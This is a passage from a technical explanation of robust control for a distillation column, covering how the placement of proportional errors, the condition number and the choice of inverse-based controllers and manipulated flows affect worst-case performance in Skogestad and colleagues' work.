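where T now describes the loop as seen from the output. The difference can be large. Skogestad and colleagues used an index of worst-case performance that has to stay below 1. It was 5.78 with errors in the flows and 0.96 when they moved the same relative errors to the output. Both bounds cover proportional errors, such as a gauge that reads 20% too high. Additive sensor noise is different again. In the linear loop it enters through the GKδ term and leaves F + GK unchanged.

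A low κ helps with actuator errors. With 20% errors, the largest amplification was 14.2 for the inverse-based controller and 1.05 for one with a κ of 1. But the controller with a κ of 1 corrected disturbances in the column's weak direction very slowly, with a time constant of 30 minutes.

A high κ doesn't always cause trouble either. When Skogestad and colleagues chose a different pair of flows to adjust, errors of 20% did little harm, even though the column and its inverse-based controller both had a κ of 71. One of these flows acted almost entirely in the column's sensitive direction and the other almost entirely in its weak direction, so an error in the second flow could no longer cause a large, unintended change in the sensitive direction.
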